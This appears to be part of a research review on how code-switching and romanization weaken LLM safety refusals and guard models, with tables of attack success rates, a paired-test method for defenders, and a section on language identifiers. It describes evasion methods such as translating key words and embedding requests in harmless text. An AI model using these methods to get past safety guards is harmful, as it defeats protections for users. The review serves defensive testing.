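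A more general problem is that integrated gradients can show that the influence of words shifted along with the answer, but not that the shift caused the answer. The method explains a particular output, and in the cases that matter the two outputs differ, with a harmless answer to the English prompt and a harmful one to the mixed-language prompt. A warning word may have lost influence because the model was writing a different answer, which would also explain why the ranks barely moved when both answers were of the same kind.

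Aswal and Jaiswal partly avoided this problem by measuring how much each word contributed to a refusal in all three versions. Warning words that stayed in English kept high scores in the mixed prompts, which is evidence against dilution. However, they had picked prompts for which plain mixing seldom worked, and that choice nearly guaranteed this result.

Changing the words is a better test of cause, and Banerjee and colleagues did this too. They ranked the words of each English question by how much an automatic toxicity score fell when they removed the word. Then they translated some of the words and had the model reply in a mixture of languages. Mistral's attack success rates for two of the languages were:

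| Version of the question | Bengali | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 19% |
| Most toxic word translated | 28% | 51% |
| Two most toxic words translated | 18% | 39% |
| Fully mixed | 64% | 76% |

Translating fairly neutral words had more effect than translating the warning words. With the neutral words translated, attack success averaged 64% to 65% across all ten languages, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions. If mixing worked mainly by hiding the warning words, translating those words should have had the largest effect. The result suggests that the surrounding words matter more, as the dilution explanation predicts.

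Banerjee and colleagues' results warrant caution for two reasons. A model may give a harmless answer because it doesn't understand a translated toxic word, and they did not count deflections. They also report no test of the unchanged English question with a mixed-language reply, so some of the increase could come from the language of the reply.

Ifebi and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result, but the two results may be compatible. They translated only the words that distinguished a harmful prompt from its harmless twin and left the rest in English. For three languages in the lowest-resource group, two of the models failed to refuse 42% to 85% of these prompts. Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so a harmless answer from a model that missed the key word would raise their rate but lower the one that Banerjee and colleagues measured.

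Dilution can also occur without a second language. Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted meaningless made-up words into spoken prompts while keeping all the original words. In single-language prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 23.6% when the added words came to half the length of the original, a bigger rise than they found from mixing languages. Some of the increase may be due to speech recognition errors, since the models often mistook made-up words for real ones.

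### Less understanding

Mixing languages makes prompts harder for models to understand. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 factual questions, in English and in mixtures of English with another language. Scores were about 11% lower on average on the mixed-language versions, and GPT-4.1's fell from 40.1 to 36.8.

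The loss of understanding depends heavily on how the languages are mixed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested whether models could still recognise satire after parts of Romanian sentences were switched to another language. Random switches lowered F1 by up to 18.8%. Switches that preserved the sentence structure lowered it by less than 5% for almost every model, and hardly at all for GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains little of how current models respond to natural code-switching. It probably matters more in artificial mixtures of many languages. Yoo and colleagues found that GPT-4o understood 99% of harmless general-knowledge questions in English and 83% in their mixtures.

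Misunderstanding should also lead to *fewer* harmful answers. Ceccatelli and colleagues checked for misunderstanding with a matching set of harmless prompts. The models did what was asked in 70.9% of cases when the prompt was in one language and in 55.7% when it mixed two languages other than English. Deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. On the harmful prompts, refusals fell from 81.5% to 69.8% and harmful answers rose by 4.5 percentage points. Even if the absence of English explains that increase, misunderstanding alone should have produced a decrease. Something else must have weakened the refusals enough to outweigh the loss of understanding.

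The exact split between deflections and harmful answers is uncertain. Two people labelled a sample of 180 responses and disagreed on 24. In 21 of those, one person labelled the response a deflection and the other labelled it a harmful answer. They never disagreed over whether a response was a refusal or a harmful answer, so the fall in refusals is more certain.

A model can understand harmful mixed-language queries better without giving more harmful answers. Of the six models for which Yoo and colleagues print scores, Qwen 1.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet understood these queries best, yet Qwen gave the largest number of harmful answers and Claude the smallest.

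The evidence is strongest for a coverage gap, and dilution plausibly contributes too. Fragmentation and misunderstanding both occur, but neither explains the harmful answers well unless the safety training also has a weakness.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would keep the meaning and the script fixed and change only the language of the key words, then only that of the neutral words. With English and Spanish, a harmless pair would be "My brother is reading a libro" and "Mi hermano is reading a book". Researchers have run parts of this test and of several others:

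| Test | Explanation it targets | What researchers have run |
|---|---|---|
| Translate only the key words, then only the neutral words | Dilution | Banerjee and colleagues did both, but did not count deflections. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the key words, and the script often changed too. |
| Misspell key words in plain English | Fragmentation | Missing from Aswal and Jaiswal, whose misspelled prompts were all mixed. |
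| Add neutral words in English or in another language, in equal amounts | Dilution | Ceccatelli and colleagues added made-up words to speech, but did not compare them with real ones. |
| Use matching harmless prompts in every form | Misunderstanding | Ceccatelli and colleagues did this for speech, and Yoo and colleagues used unmatched harmless questions. |
| Add safety training in more languages and change nothing else | Coverage gap | The retraining by Aswal and Jaiswal comes closest, but it covered only Hindi mixed with English. |

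The English-Spanish prompts in the paired test by Zhou and colleagues are close to ideal because the meaning stays the same and the script barely changes. Repeating the test with deflections counted separately, and with the key words and neutral words translated in turn, would greatly help to distinguish dilution from misunderstanding.

Misspelled English would be the easiest test to add, since it needs no translators and leaves the language unchanged. If misspellings increased harmful answers about as much as mixing languages does, a defender would have reason to work on handling misspellings before adding languages.

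## Measuring what a guard model loses on mixed-language prompts

A guard model is easier to test than a chatbot because it returns a label instead of an answer that someone has to judge. In most published tests, guards miss more harmful prompts when the languages are mixed than when the same prompts are in English. The increase ranges from a few percentage points to almost half of the harmful prompts, depending on the guard. In one test with Tamil-English posts, however, the system let fewer hateful posts through and flagged more harmless ones. Romanizing a prompt or translating all of it can increase misses more than mixing does. Because the results vary so much, defenders need to test their own guard on the kinds of text their users write.

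### Running a paired test

For a guard, a paired test counts the decisions that change with the written form of a prompt.

1. Choose prompts with known labels, harmless ones included. Some of the harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones. Akinode and colleagues, for example, used a request for ways to get an edge in online exams as the harmless counterpart of a request for ways to cheat in them. Without harmless prompts, a guard that flags everything it can't read gets a perfect score.

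2. Write every prompt in each form that users are likely to use. For Hindi speakers, that means English, Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters, and mixtures of Hindi and English in one script and in two. Keep everything else the same, including the safety policy in the guard's instructions. When Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, replaced the default policy with one written for the dataset, Llama Guard 2's F1 on one set of non-English prompts rose from 35.8 to 51.8. A change of policy between forms could easily hide a language effect.

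3. Ask bilingual speakers to compare each version with the original, without showing them the guard's verdicts. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, used a simple scale for checking translations: 0 if the safety label no longer fits, 1 if the label fits but most of the meaning has changed, and 2 if both survive. Repair any prompt that scores below 2 or drop it in every form, and report how many were dropped.

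4. Freeze the thresholds. Many guards produce a score, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Use the threshold of the deployed system, or choose one on separate English prompts, and then leave it alone. Choosing a new threshold for each form would hide part of the loss, because the deployed guard applies the same one to everything.

5. Measure how often the guard changes its verdict for no good reason, by sending the original prompts again with only the spacing changed.

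6. Count the changed decisions in both directions, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. This gives four counts: harmful prompts newly missed, harmful prompts newly caught, harmless prompts newly flagged and harmless prompts newly cleared.

The fifth step comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tested 19 guards that check the actions of AI agents and translated only the user's request. For one guard, the model GLM 5.2, translating the request into German changed 6.6% of the verdicts. Changing only the spacing changed 6.1%, so the German result is little evidence of a language effect. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing differed.

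The sixth step needs some arithmetic. Suppose that a guard gets 1,000 harmful prompts in English and in a mixed form. It catches 60 of them only in English and 40 only in the mixed form. The unsafe-as-safe rate then rises by two points, although 100 decisions changed. McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues used, checks whether the imbalance between the two directions could be chance:

χ² = (|*n*₁ − *n*₂| − 1)² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

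Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of changes in each direction. For 60 and 40 the result is 3.61, just under the usual cutoff of 3.84, so the rise could be chance. For 65 and 35 it is 8.41, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The test doesn't measure how many decisions changed overall. If the guard reversed its verdict on every prompt, with 500 changes in each direction, the result would be almost zero.

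The same counts give a rough margin of error for the change in the rate, 1.96 × √(*n*₁ + *n*₂) / *N*, where *N* is the number of harmful prompts. With 100 changes among 1,000 prompts, the margin is about two points. With 20 changes among 200 prompts, it is 4.4 points, so a test of that size will miss small losses. Near-copies of a prompt don't count as extra prompts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 1,220 test cases but only 58 different user requests, and they acknowledge their margins are probably too narrow.

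### Bangla in three forms

*BanglaShield*, from October 2026, includes the most informative paired test of guards so far. Kabir and colleagues used 2,049 test prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, in Bangla script, in romanized form and in a mixed form. In the mixed form, software had replaced about 40% of the words and left the rest in Bangla script. Six general language models classified the prompts, as did three guard models: Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and IndicGuard, which covers ten languages of India. The results, in percent, were:

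| Classifier | Unsafe-as-safe: Bangla script | Unsafe-as-safe: mixed | Unsafe-as-safe: romanized | False positives: Bangla script | False positives: mixed | False positives: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
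| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |

Mixing languages raised the rate at which each guard labeled unsafe prompts as safe by only two to three percentage points. Romanization roughly doubled that rate for PolyGuard and IndicGuard. For these two guards, and for the language models on average, changing the script hurt performance far more than changing the language.

Romanizing the prompts raised the share of unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 caught from 43% to 48%, but it also raised the share of safe prompts it wrongly flagged from 1% to 20%. The model was more likely to flag any romanized prompt, whether safe or unsafe. A test without safe prompts would have shown this as an improvement.

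The unsafe-as-safe rates are high partly because "unsafe" is defined broadly. The definition includes insults and prejudiced remarks that don't ask for harmful help, which many guards are not meant to block. The rates for the most serious prompts are lower but follow the same pattern. PolyGuard missed 16.2% of these prompts in Bangla script, 18.6% in mixed form and 44.5% in romanized form.

The labels are also rough because Kabir and colleagues assigned them by rule from the source datasets' categories. For example, every prompt in one dataset's "Mental Health" category counts as harmful, regardless of its content. Some of the "missed" prompts may therefore be harmless, which would inflate the rates in all three forms but should have little effect on the differences between them.

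The false positive rates are less reliable. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints that the researchers turned into questions for customer service. Hardly any guard should flag those, so a rate of 1% or 2% is weak evidence of how a guard handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Llama Guard 3's 19.8% also looks worse given that most of the prompts are so clearly safe.

The comparison between script and mixing may be unfair because romanization changed every word and mixing changed two in five, which could give romanization a larger effect. However, the amount of mixing made little difference within the range tested. The language models' accuracy was 1.5 to 2 points lower than in Bangla script both when the software had replaced fewer than 38% of the words and when it had replaced more than 46%.

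The more serious gap is that the test has no prompts that mix English with *romanized* Bangla, the Bangla equivalent of "My brother kitab padh raha hai". People who write Bangla in Latin letters can mix in English without changing keyboards. A guard that misses 60% of unsafe romanized prompts will probably miss many of these mixed prompts too, but the table doesn't include a rate for them. Kabir and colleagues also didn't include an English version, so their results don't show how much less protection the guard provides when a user switches away from English.

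A missed prompt only does harm if the main model then complies. Kabir and colleagues combined the guards' verdicts with the six language models' own answers to the harmful and severe prompts. Without a guard, the models complied with 35.8% of these prompts in Bangla script and 34.0% in romanized form. With IndicGuard checking the input, the figures fell to 16.5% and 22.6%. The guard therefore prevented more than half of the harmful answers in Bangla script but only a third in romanized form. This is a real loss of protection, but smaller than the doubled unsafe-as-safe rate suggests. The exact figures are uncertain because the two AI judges agreed in only 48% of cases on whether a model had complied, and a third model had to decide most of the rest.

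Romanization may not weaken every classifier. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Urdu, reports that verdicts were most stable on romanized Urdu, alone or mixed with English, and less stable on text in Nastaliq, the usual Urdu script. The paper suggests this is because romanized Urdu shares more words and word pieces with English. But the test was not paired, since each form came from a different dataset, and the mixed dataset was labeled for emotions, not harm. The Bangla result is stronger evidence, but it may not hold for every language.

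### Comparisons with English

The MrGuard paper provides the missing English baseline. Yang and colleagues trained their own guard and compared it with five existing ones, and theirs lost the least performance. Like Yoo and colleagues, they used the MultiJail prompts, but they mixed English with only one other language at a time. They also tested prompts in one language surrounded by unrelated harmless questions in another.

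All of the prompts are harmful, so a guard can't produce a false positive and its precision is always 100%. F1 then depends only on recall, which equals F1 / (2 − F1) when F1 is written as a fraction. The table gives F1 and, in brackets, the share of harmful prompts missed, calculated from this formula. Where a score is an average over languages, the formula somewhat overstates the share missed.

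| Guard | English | English mixed with another language | One language, average of seven | The same, with unrelated text around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.69 (23%) | 45.59 (70%) | 36.03 (78%) | 2.42 (99%) |
| DuoGuard | 90.62 (17%) | 71.22 (45%) | 51.90 (65%) | 0.58 (over 99%) |
| GuardReasoner | 95.35 (9%) | 92.95 (13%) | 85.09 (26%) | 78.78 (35%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.68 (32%) | 77.12 (37%) | 77.08 (37%) | 8.65 (95%) |
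| WildGuard | 95.17 (9%) | 81.83 (31%) | 62.79 (54%) | 45.57 (70%) |

A guard model's English score is a poor guide to how much worse it does on mixed-language prompts. WildGuard and GuardReasoner scored almost the same in English, but WildGuard missed more than twice as many mixed-language prompts as GuardReasoner. Training language doesn't explain the difference, because both were trained only on English examples. Llama Guard 3 did only a little worse on mixed-language prompts than in English, but it had the lowest English score.

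None of the five guards did clearly worse on mixed prompts than on fully non-English ones. Four did better on the mixed prompts than on the average of seven languages, and Llama Guard 3 did equally well on both. English is one of the seven, so the average for the other six must be lower still in most cases. The English words left in a mixed prompt apparently help these guards. This agrees with the tests on chatbots, where translating the whole prompt accounted for most of the rise in harmful answers.

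Every guard lost less from language mixing on XSafety, a second set of harmful prompts. Aegis 2.0's score fell from 66.22 to 39.30, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 64.48 to 61.08.

The numbers in the last column are the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. With unrelated text around the request, Llama Guard 3's score fell from 77.08 to 8.65 on MultiJail and from 61.50 to 6.37 on XSafety. The surrounding questions were always in the same language, and Yang and colleagues did not try the same questions in English. The guard may therefore have failed because of the other language, or because the request was a small part of a mostly harmless text. If the second explanation is right, language identification would not solve the problem, since an attacker could write everything in English. Adding the same amount of harmless English text would be an easy way to find out. WildGuard and GuardReasoner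 lost much less, so a guard can learn to find a request inside other text.

An earlier test also found that three of four guards did at least as well on mixed-language prompts as on non-English ones. In 2024, Yang and colleagues gave the guards the harmful prompts from MultiJail in English, in other languages and in mixed form. MD-Judge scored 92.3 in English, 37.1 in other languages and 49.6 on mixed prompts. Aegis-Defensive scored 94.5, 83.8 and 86.3. Llama Guard 2 scored about 63 on both other languages and mixed prompts, while Llama Guard 3 scored 76.7 on other languages and 75.3 on mixed prompts.

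That paper also shows how a test set without harmless prompts can mislead. On XSafety, which contains only unsafe prompts, Aegis-Defensive seemed to do better in other languages than in English, with an F1 of 73.1 against 67.6. On a dataset that includes harmless prompts, it had a high false positive rate in low-resource languages. It was probably flagging many prompts because of their language rather than their content.

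Three of these tests include Llama Guard 3, so their results can be compared. Mixing languages raised the share of harmful prompts the guard missed by about three percentage points in the Bangla test, five in the MrGuard paper and seven in the 2024 test. These results agree fairly well, given that the baselines and mixtures differ. Mixing alone seems to be a modest problem, at least for this guard.

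Most of these guards are one to two years old, and larger current models may lose less. Among the agent guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in error rates when the request was in another language. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters clearly missed more attacks, while open models with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless actions. However, Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request altogether, so its stability comes from ignoring the request and doesn't show how well it would judge a mixed-language prompt that it had to read.

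### When the errors run the other way

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) tests a system in which a detector scores each post for hatefulness between 0 and 1. The system allows posts below a lower threshold, flags posts above an upper one and sends the rest to human reviewers.

The two thresholds, 0.031 and 0.80, were chosen on 738 English posts to send as few posts as possible to review while allowing at most 5% of the hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of the non-hateful ones. With both thresholds fixed, the system then processed 3,017 other posts in English, in a Tamil-English mixture and in Tamil.

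| Measure | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts wrongly allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Posts sent to human review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differ from English | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Mixing languages changed the system's decision on about 800 of the 3,017 posts. The system let fewer hateful posts through, an improvement on the measure safety teams tend to watch most closely. But it also flagged more harmless posts by people who mix languages, and it gave reviewers more work. A platform with 10,000 mixed-language posts a day would have to review 2,970 of them instead of 1,380. In one case, the system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged the Tamil-English version of the sentence.

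The detector may have had much the same problem as the guard models, even though its results look like the opposite. Its lower threshold of 0.031 is very strict, since the system allows a post only if the detector is nearly certain that it is harmless. When unfamiliar text makes the detector less certain, scores move away from zero and posts go to review, which creates extra work. In a guard model, the same loss of certainty can lead to missed attacks. Suppose that a hateful post scores 0.9 in English and 0.3 in a mixture of languages. This system sends the mixed version to a reviewer, but a guard with a single threshold at 0.5 lets it pass.

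The changes by label fit this reading. Of the hateful posts that the system flagged in English, it sent 11.2% to review in mixed form. A guard limited to "safe" and "unsafe" would presumably have passed some of these. Of the hateful posts that the system allowed in English, it still allowed only 8.6% in mixed form. Among harmless posts, 34% of those allowed in English went to review in mixed form, and 28% of those sent to review in English were flagged.

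The detector was a small multilingual model trained on English posts, and other detectors behaved very differently. With MetaHateBERT, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. With HateBERT, no decision changed, because the system sent every post to review in both forms. A low number of changed decisions is therefore a good result only if the original decisions were useful.

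### What averages hide

Someone who monitored only the amount of review work would miss the MetaHateBERT result. The share of items sent to review hardly moved, from 46.3% to 44.3%, while 60.8% of individual decisions changed. An average can stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The clearest example comes from Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*. They collected prompts for image generators from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India, who were free to write in the languages they preferred. Many of the prompts mixed languages. The researchers translated the non-English parts of these into English and ran both versions through two filters, Google's guard model ShieldGemma and Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity. As shares of all the mixed prompts, the verdicts were:

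| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Perspective flagged about the same share of prompts in English (20.9%) as in mixed form (20.6%), but not the same prompts. A quarter of those it flagged in English passed when mixed, and it flagged nearly as many others only when they were mixed. For ShieldGemma, 39% of the prompts flagged in English passed when mixed.

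Some mixed-language prompts clearly get around these filters, as Rastogi and colleagues conclude, but changes from safe to unsafe are almost as frequent, so instability describes the result better than a one-way weakness does. For example, a request for an image of a man holding a rope was rated safe in English but unsafe with the Hausa word *igiya* for "rope". Instability helps an attacker who can try several versions, even if the average block rate is unchanged, because one success is enough. It also blocks ordinary users more or less at random.

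The comparison also lacks a correct label for each prompt. The students had looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produced harmful images, and the table compares a filter only with itself. A paired test needs labels because a changed verdict doesn't show which verdict was right.

The Bangla results have the same feature in milder form. Mixing lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by only 1.5 points, but 7.2% of its verdicts went from correct to wrong and 5.6% from wrong to correct. The six language models each labeled only 35% to 46% of the prompts correctly in all three forms. Kabir and colleagues' average over models also hides differences. Under mixing, the unsafe-as-safe rate rose by 2.1 points on average, but it rose by 8.7 points for Command A+ and fell by 3.4 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

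A few prompts can also account for much of the change in a guard's verdicts. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the requests into Turkish, one guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts overall. But on a single request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, the share of the agent's steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%, which could matter more to a travel company than the overall rate. Long requests with several numbered tasks caused similar jumps in several guards, so a test set should include such requests.

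*Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends reporting results separately by the share of switched words, by script, and by whether the switch falls between words or inside one. Results should also be separated by label and type of harm, but each division leaves fewer prompts per group. A set of 1,000 harmful prompts split by two scripts and three levels of mixing leaves about 170 in each group, and the margin of error grows to four or five percentage points if a tenth of the decisions change. It's better to choose two or three divisions in advance than to search through dozens afterwards for the worst result.

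### Word substitution and natural switching

Most of these tests used software-generated mixed-language prompts. The simplest method, which Kabir and colleagues used, translates the whole prompt, matches each word with its translation, and swaps in some of the translated words. It needs few resources and lets researchers control how much of the text changes, but it doesn't follow the grammar of either language and can destroy the meaning.

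One of Kabir and colleagues' safe prompts asks, in Bangla, "How should I ask the seller for help?" In the mixed version, the software replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for", so the sentence no longer mentions help. If the same thing happens to the key word of a harmful prompt, the guard may be right to call the result safe, but the test will count a miss. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked the mixed and romanized prompts by hand. Such errors would tend to exaggerate the effect of mixing, so they can't easily explain why it was so small. They are a greater concern for romanization, where the effect was large, although romanization was only supposed to change the spelling.

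Software that mixes languages more freely also makes mistakes. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues inspected 500 of their generated pairs and eventually removed about 1,000 rows, a quarter of the total, for problems such as changed meaning, malformed text and labels that no longer fitted. Removing them was right, but the remaining posts may be cleaner and easier than what people really write.

The way the software chooses where to switch languages affects the error rate. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, most models had the fewest false positives when the switches followed the grammatical structure of the sentence and the most when they were random. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose false-positive rate stayed between 26% and 30% with every method. The task was to recognise satire, so the rates don't apply to safety, but the pattern suggests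 that a test with random substitutions will overstate a guard's false-positive rate for real bilingual users.

A reasonable compromise is to have a language model generate mixed prompts from a few human-written examples, then have native speakers correct them. Akinode and colleagues gave the model three examples per language, each written by a fluent bilingual speaker. The corrections take time, which is why their mixed set has no isiXhosa, but a defender who needs a few hundred prompts in one or two language pairs can probably manage them.

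Natural messages are the best material for measuring false positives. A company can take harmless mixed-language messages from its own users, with suitable privacy protection, and have bilingual staff translate them into English. This reverses the usual direction of translation, as Rastogi and colleagues did, so any awkwardness from translation appears in the English version, which guard models handle best. The harmful half of the test will usually have to start from existing English prompts, because real attacks in a given language pair are rare and someone has to label them.

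If the budget allows only one check on synthetic material, that check should compare how the guard handles the harmless half in natural and substituted form. If the guard flags many more of the substituted messages, the substitutions are probably distorting the results for harmful prompts as well.

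## Choosing a language identifier and testing it on short text

A system that chooses a filter or translator by the language of the prompt needs a reliable language identifier. Good identifiers rarely mislabel a clean paragraph in a widely used language, but they make many more mistakes on text that is short, informal or romanized, as chat messages often are. Published results can narrow the choice to two or three identifiers, but choosing between those requires testing them on the deployment's own messages.

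Most published tests assume each text has only one language, so a good score doesn't mean that an identifier would detect a second language.

### From text to label

Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Language Identification in Texts*, describe the general recipe. The developer chooses a way to represent text and builds a model of each language from labelled examples. The identifier then measures how well a new text fits each model and picks the best fit. In fastText, a classifier whose design GlotLID, OpenLID and several other identifiers share, the steps are:

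1. Split the text into words and short character sequences. "Kitab", for example, contains "kit", "ita" and "tab".
2. Look up a vector for each piece, which is a list of numbers from training, and average the vectors.
3. Score every language by comparing the average with that language's weights, another list of numbers from training.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and report the language with the highest one.

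For a text with *n* pieces, whose vectors are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and a language ℓ with weights *w*(ℓ), the formulas are:

*h* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

*s*(ℓ) = *w*(ℓ) · *h*

*p*(ℓ) = exp(*s*(ℓ)) / Σ exp(*s*(*k*)), with the sum over all languages *k* that the identifier knows

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Character sequences let the identifier use words it has never seen as evidence of the language, because a language's typical endings and letter combinations recur in new words.

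Suppose an identifier covers only three languages and gets the message "pan", which means "bread" in Spanish, "Mr" in Polish and a cooking pot in English. The user then adds "con queso" ("with cheese") and "ok". The scores below are invented, and each word counts as one piece.

| Message | Scores of the newest word (Spanish, Polish, English) | Spanish | Polish | English | Odds of Spanish against English |
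|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pan | 3, 3, 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 to 1 |
| pan con | 6, 1, 3 | 77% | 6% | 17% | 4.5 to 1 |
| pan con queso | 9, 1, 0 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 55 to 1 |
| pan con queso ok | 3, 3, 3 | 92% | 4% | 5% | 20 to 1 |

After "con", the average score is (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 for Spanish and (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 for English. The odds of Spanish over English are exp(4.5 − 3), or about 4.5 to 1. "Ok" fits all three languages equally well, but it lowers the odds from 55 to 20 by pulling the averages closer together. Names and numbers can have the same effect.

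*What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes UniLID, an identifier that accumulates evidence across tokens instead of averaging it. UniLID estimates how frequent each token in a tokenizer's vocabulary is in each language. For a new text, it finds the most probable way to split the text into tokens in each language, multiplies the frequencies of those tokens, and picks the language with the largest product. If "con" were 20 times as frequent in Spanish as in English, each occurrence would multiply the odds of Spanish over English by 20, and an "ok" equally frequent in both would leave them unchanged. The odds can therefore become very large in a long text, so a probability of 95% from UniLID needn't mean the same as 95% from fastText.

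### Text length

Recent measurements mostly cover texts longer than a typical chat message. Meister and colleagues compared UniLID with fastText on Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages. At 101 to 150 characters, UniLID was right 93.0% of the time and fastText 90.7%. Above 1,000 characters, the figures were 96.6% and 96.3%, so length matters fairly little once a text passes 100 characters. Every paragraph in the test was longer than that, so the results don't cover texts as short as the Hindi-English prompt about a birthday book, which has 71 characters.

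Van Der Goot (2025), in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, compared five types of identifier on texts of up to 10, 100 and 1,000 characters and concluded that 100 are enough for robust results. Below that, the clearest recent figures come from a small test in *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026), with only six languages:

| Length in characters | All six languages | Turkish | English | Dutch |
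|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 84.0% | 100% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| 50 to 150 | 95.6% | 100% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Over 150 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The identifier in this test compares the frequencies of single characters, and one that also uses longer sequences should do better. But choosing among six languages is much easier than choosing among hundreds, so the 84% isn't necessarily an underestimate. The results for Turkish and Dutch also differed, so a deployment needs a separate figure for each of its languages.

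Jauhiainen and colleagues mention a 1965 program that classified single words as English, Swedish or Finnish with 76% accuracy. Modern identifiers have far more training text, but they still can't tell which language "pan" belongs to when it appears alone, because the word exists in several languages.

Short text is especially hard to identify when it also differs from the training text. Meister and colleagues trained UniLID and fastText on Wikipedia, then tested them in 201 languages on Tatoeba, a collection of mostly short sentences contributed by volunteers. UniLID's macro-F1 fell from about 96% on Wikipedia to 42% on Tatoeba, and fastText's fell from about 95% to 16%. The test was harsh, with only 500 training paragraphs per language, and an identifier trained on more varied text should have a smaller drop. Even so, a score on Wikipedia doesn't predict how well an identifier will work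 on chat messages.

Joining a short message to the user's earlier ones gives the identifier more text. This works as long as the user sticks to one language. But the students in Curaçao and Aruba often changed language between messages, so with joined text the identifier would often have mislabeled their newest message.

### Related languages

Some sentences have no single correct label. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected 655 sentences, averaging about six words, that annotators accepted in both languages. According to the results table, OpenLID labelled 91% of them Czech and GlotLID 83%, although the paper's text puts both above 90%. FastText's own identifier labelled 62% Slovak. None of these labels is exactly wrong, but a company relying on OpenLID could conclude that it had hardly any Slovak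 users.

More text doesn't always help identifiers tell similar languages apart. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested identifiers on Twitter users from the region where people speak Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, using many tweets per user. Of the users who wrote Serbian in Latin letters, OpenLID-v3 recognised 31% and GlotLID 24%. All of OpenLID-v3's "Serbian" labels were correct, but only 37% of its "Bosnian" labels were. The previous version, OpenLID-v2, had no label for Serbian in Latin letters, so it labelled such text Bosnian or Croatian. A manual check of a large web collection built with that version found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

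Names cause some of these mistakes. "Tome se niko ne raduje" means "Nobody is looking forward to that", but an identifier labelled it Slovenian, apparently because *Tome* is also a common Slovenian name. In a sample of errors on parliamentary speeches, names accounted for 6% and shared vocabulary for 21%. Another 20% of the texts were ambiguous even to the person checking them.

Whether such errors matter depends on what the system does with the label. If the same filter handles Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian equally well, confusing them does no harm, and the developer can merge the three labels, as Fedorova and colleagues did for eight Arabic dialects. Confusing Hindi with Urdu is more serious if the filter covers only one of them. A defender should group the labels by what the system will do with them and count only mistakes between groups.

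### Romanized text and informal spelling

Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart by their scripts, but romanization removes that clue. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, give the example of a word for "complete" that people romanize as "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" or "sumpoorn" in both languages. On a benchmark for the languages of India, the best earlier identifiers were right almost 99% of the time in the original scripts and just over 80% in Latin letters. A fastText identifier scored 71.5% on the romanized text.

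Much of that loss came from the training data. The earlier identifiers were trained on text romanized by software that spelled each word the same way every time. Benton and colleagues had their software vary the spelling as people do, which raised a simple fastText model's F1 from 74.7% to 85.4%. Adding real romanized text from the web raised it to 88.2%.

Software-romanized text also makes a bad test. One of the earlier identifiers scored 96.0% on it but only 80.4% on similar sentences romanized by people, so a defender who tested on the software's output would have missed about four-fifths of the errors. Even 80.4% may be optimistic for a chatbot, because the benchmark contains full sentences and covers only 20 languages.

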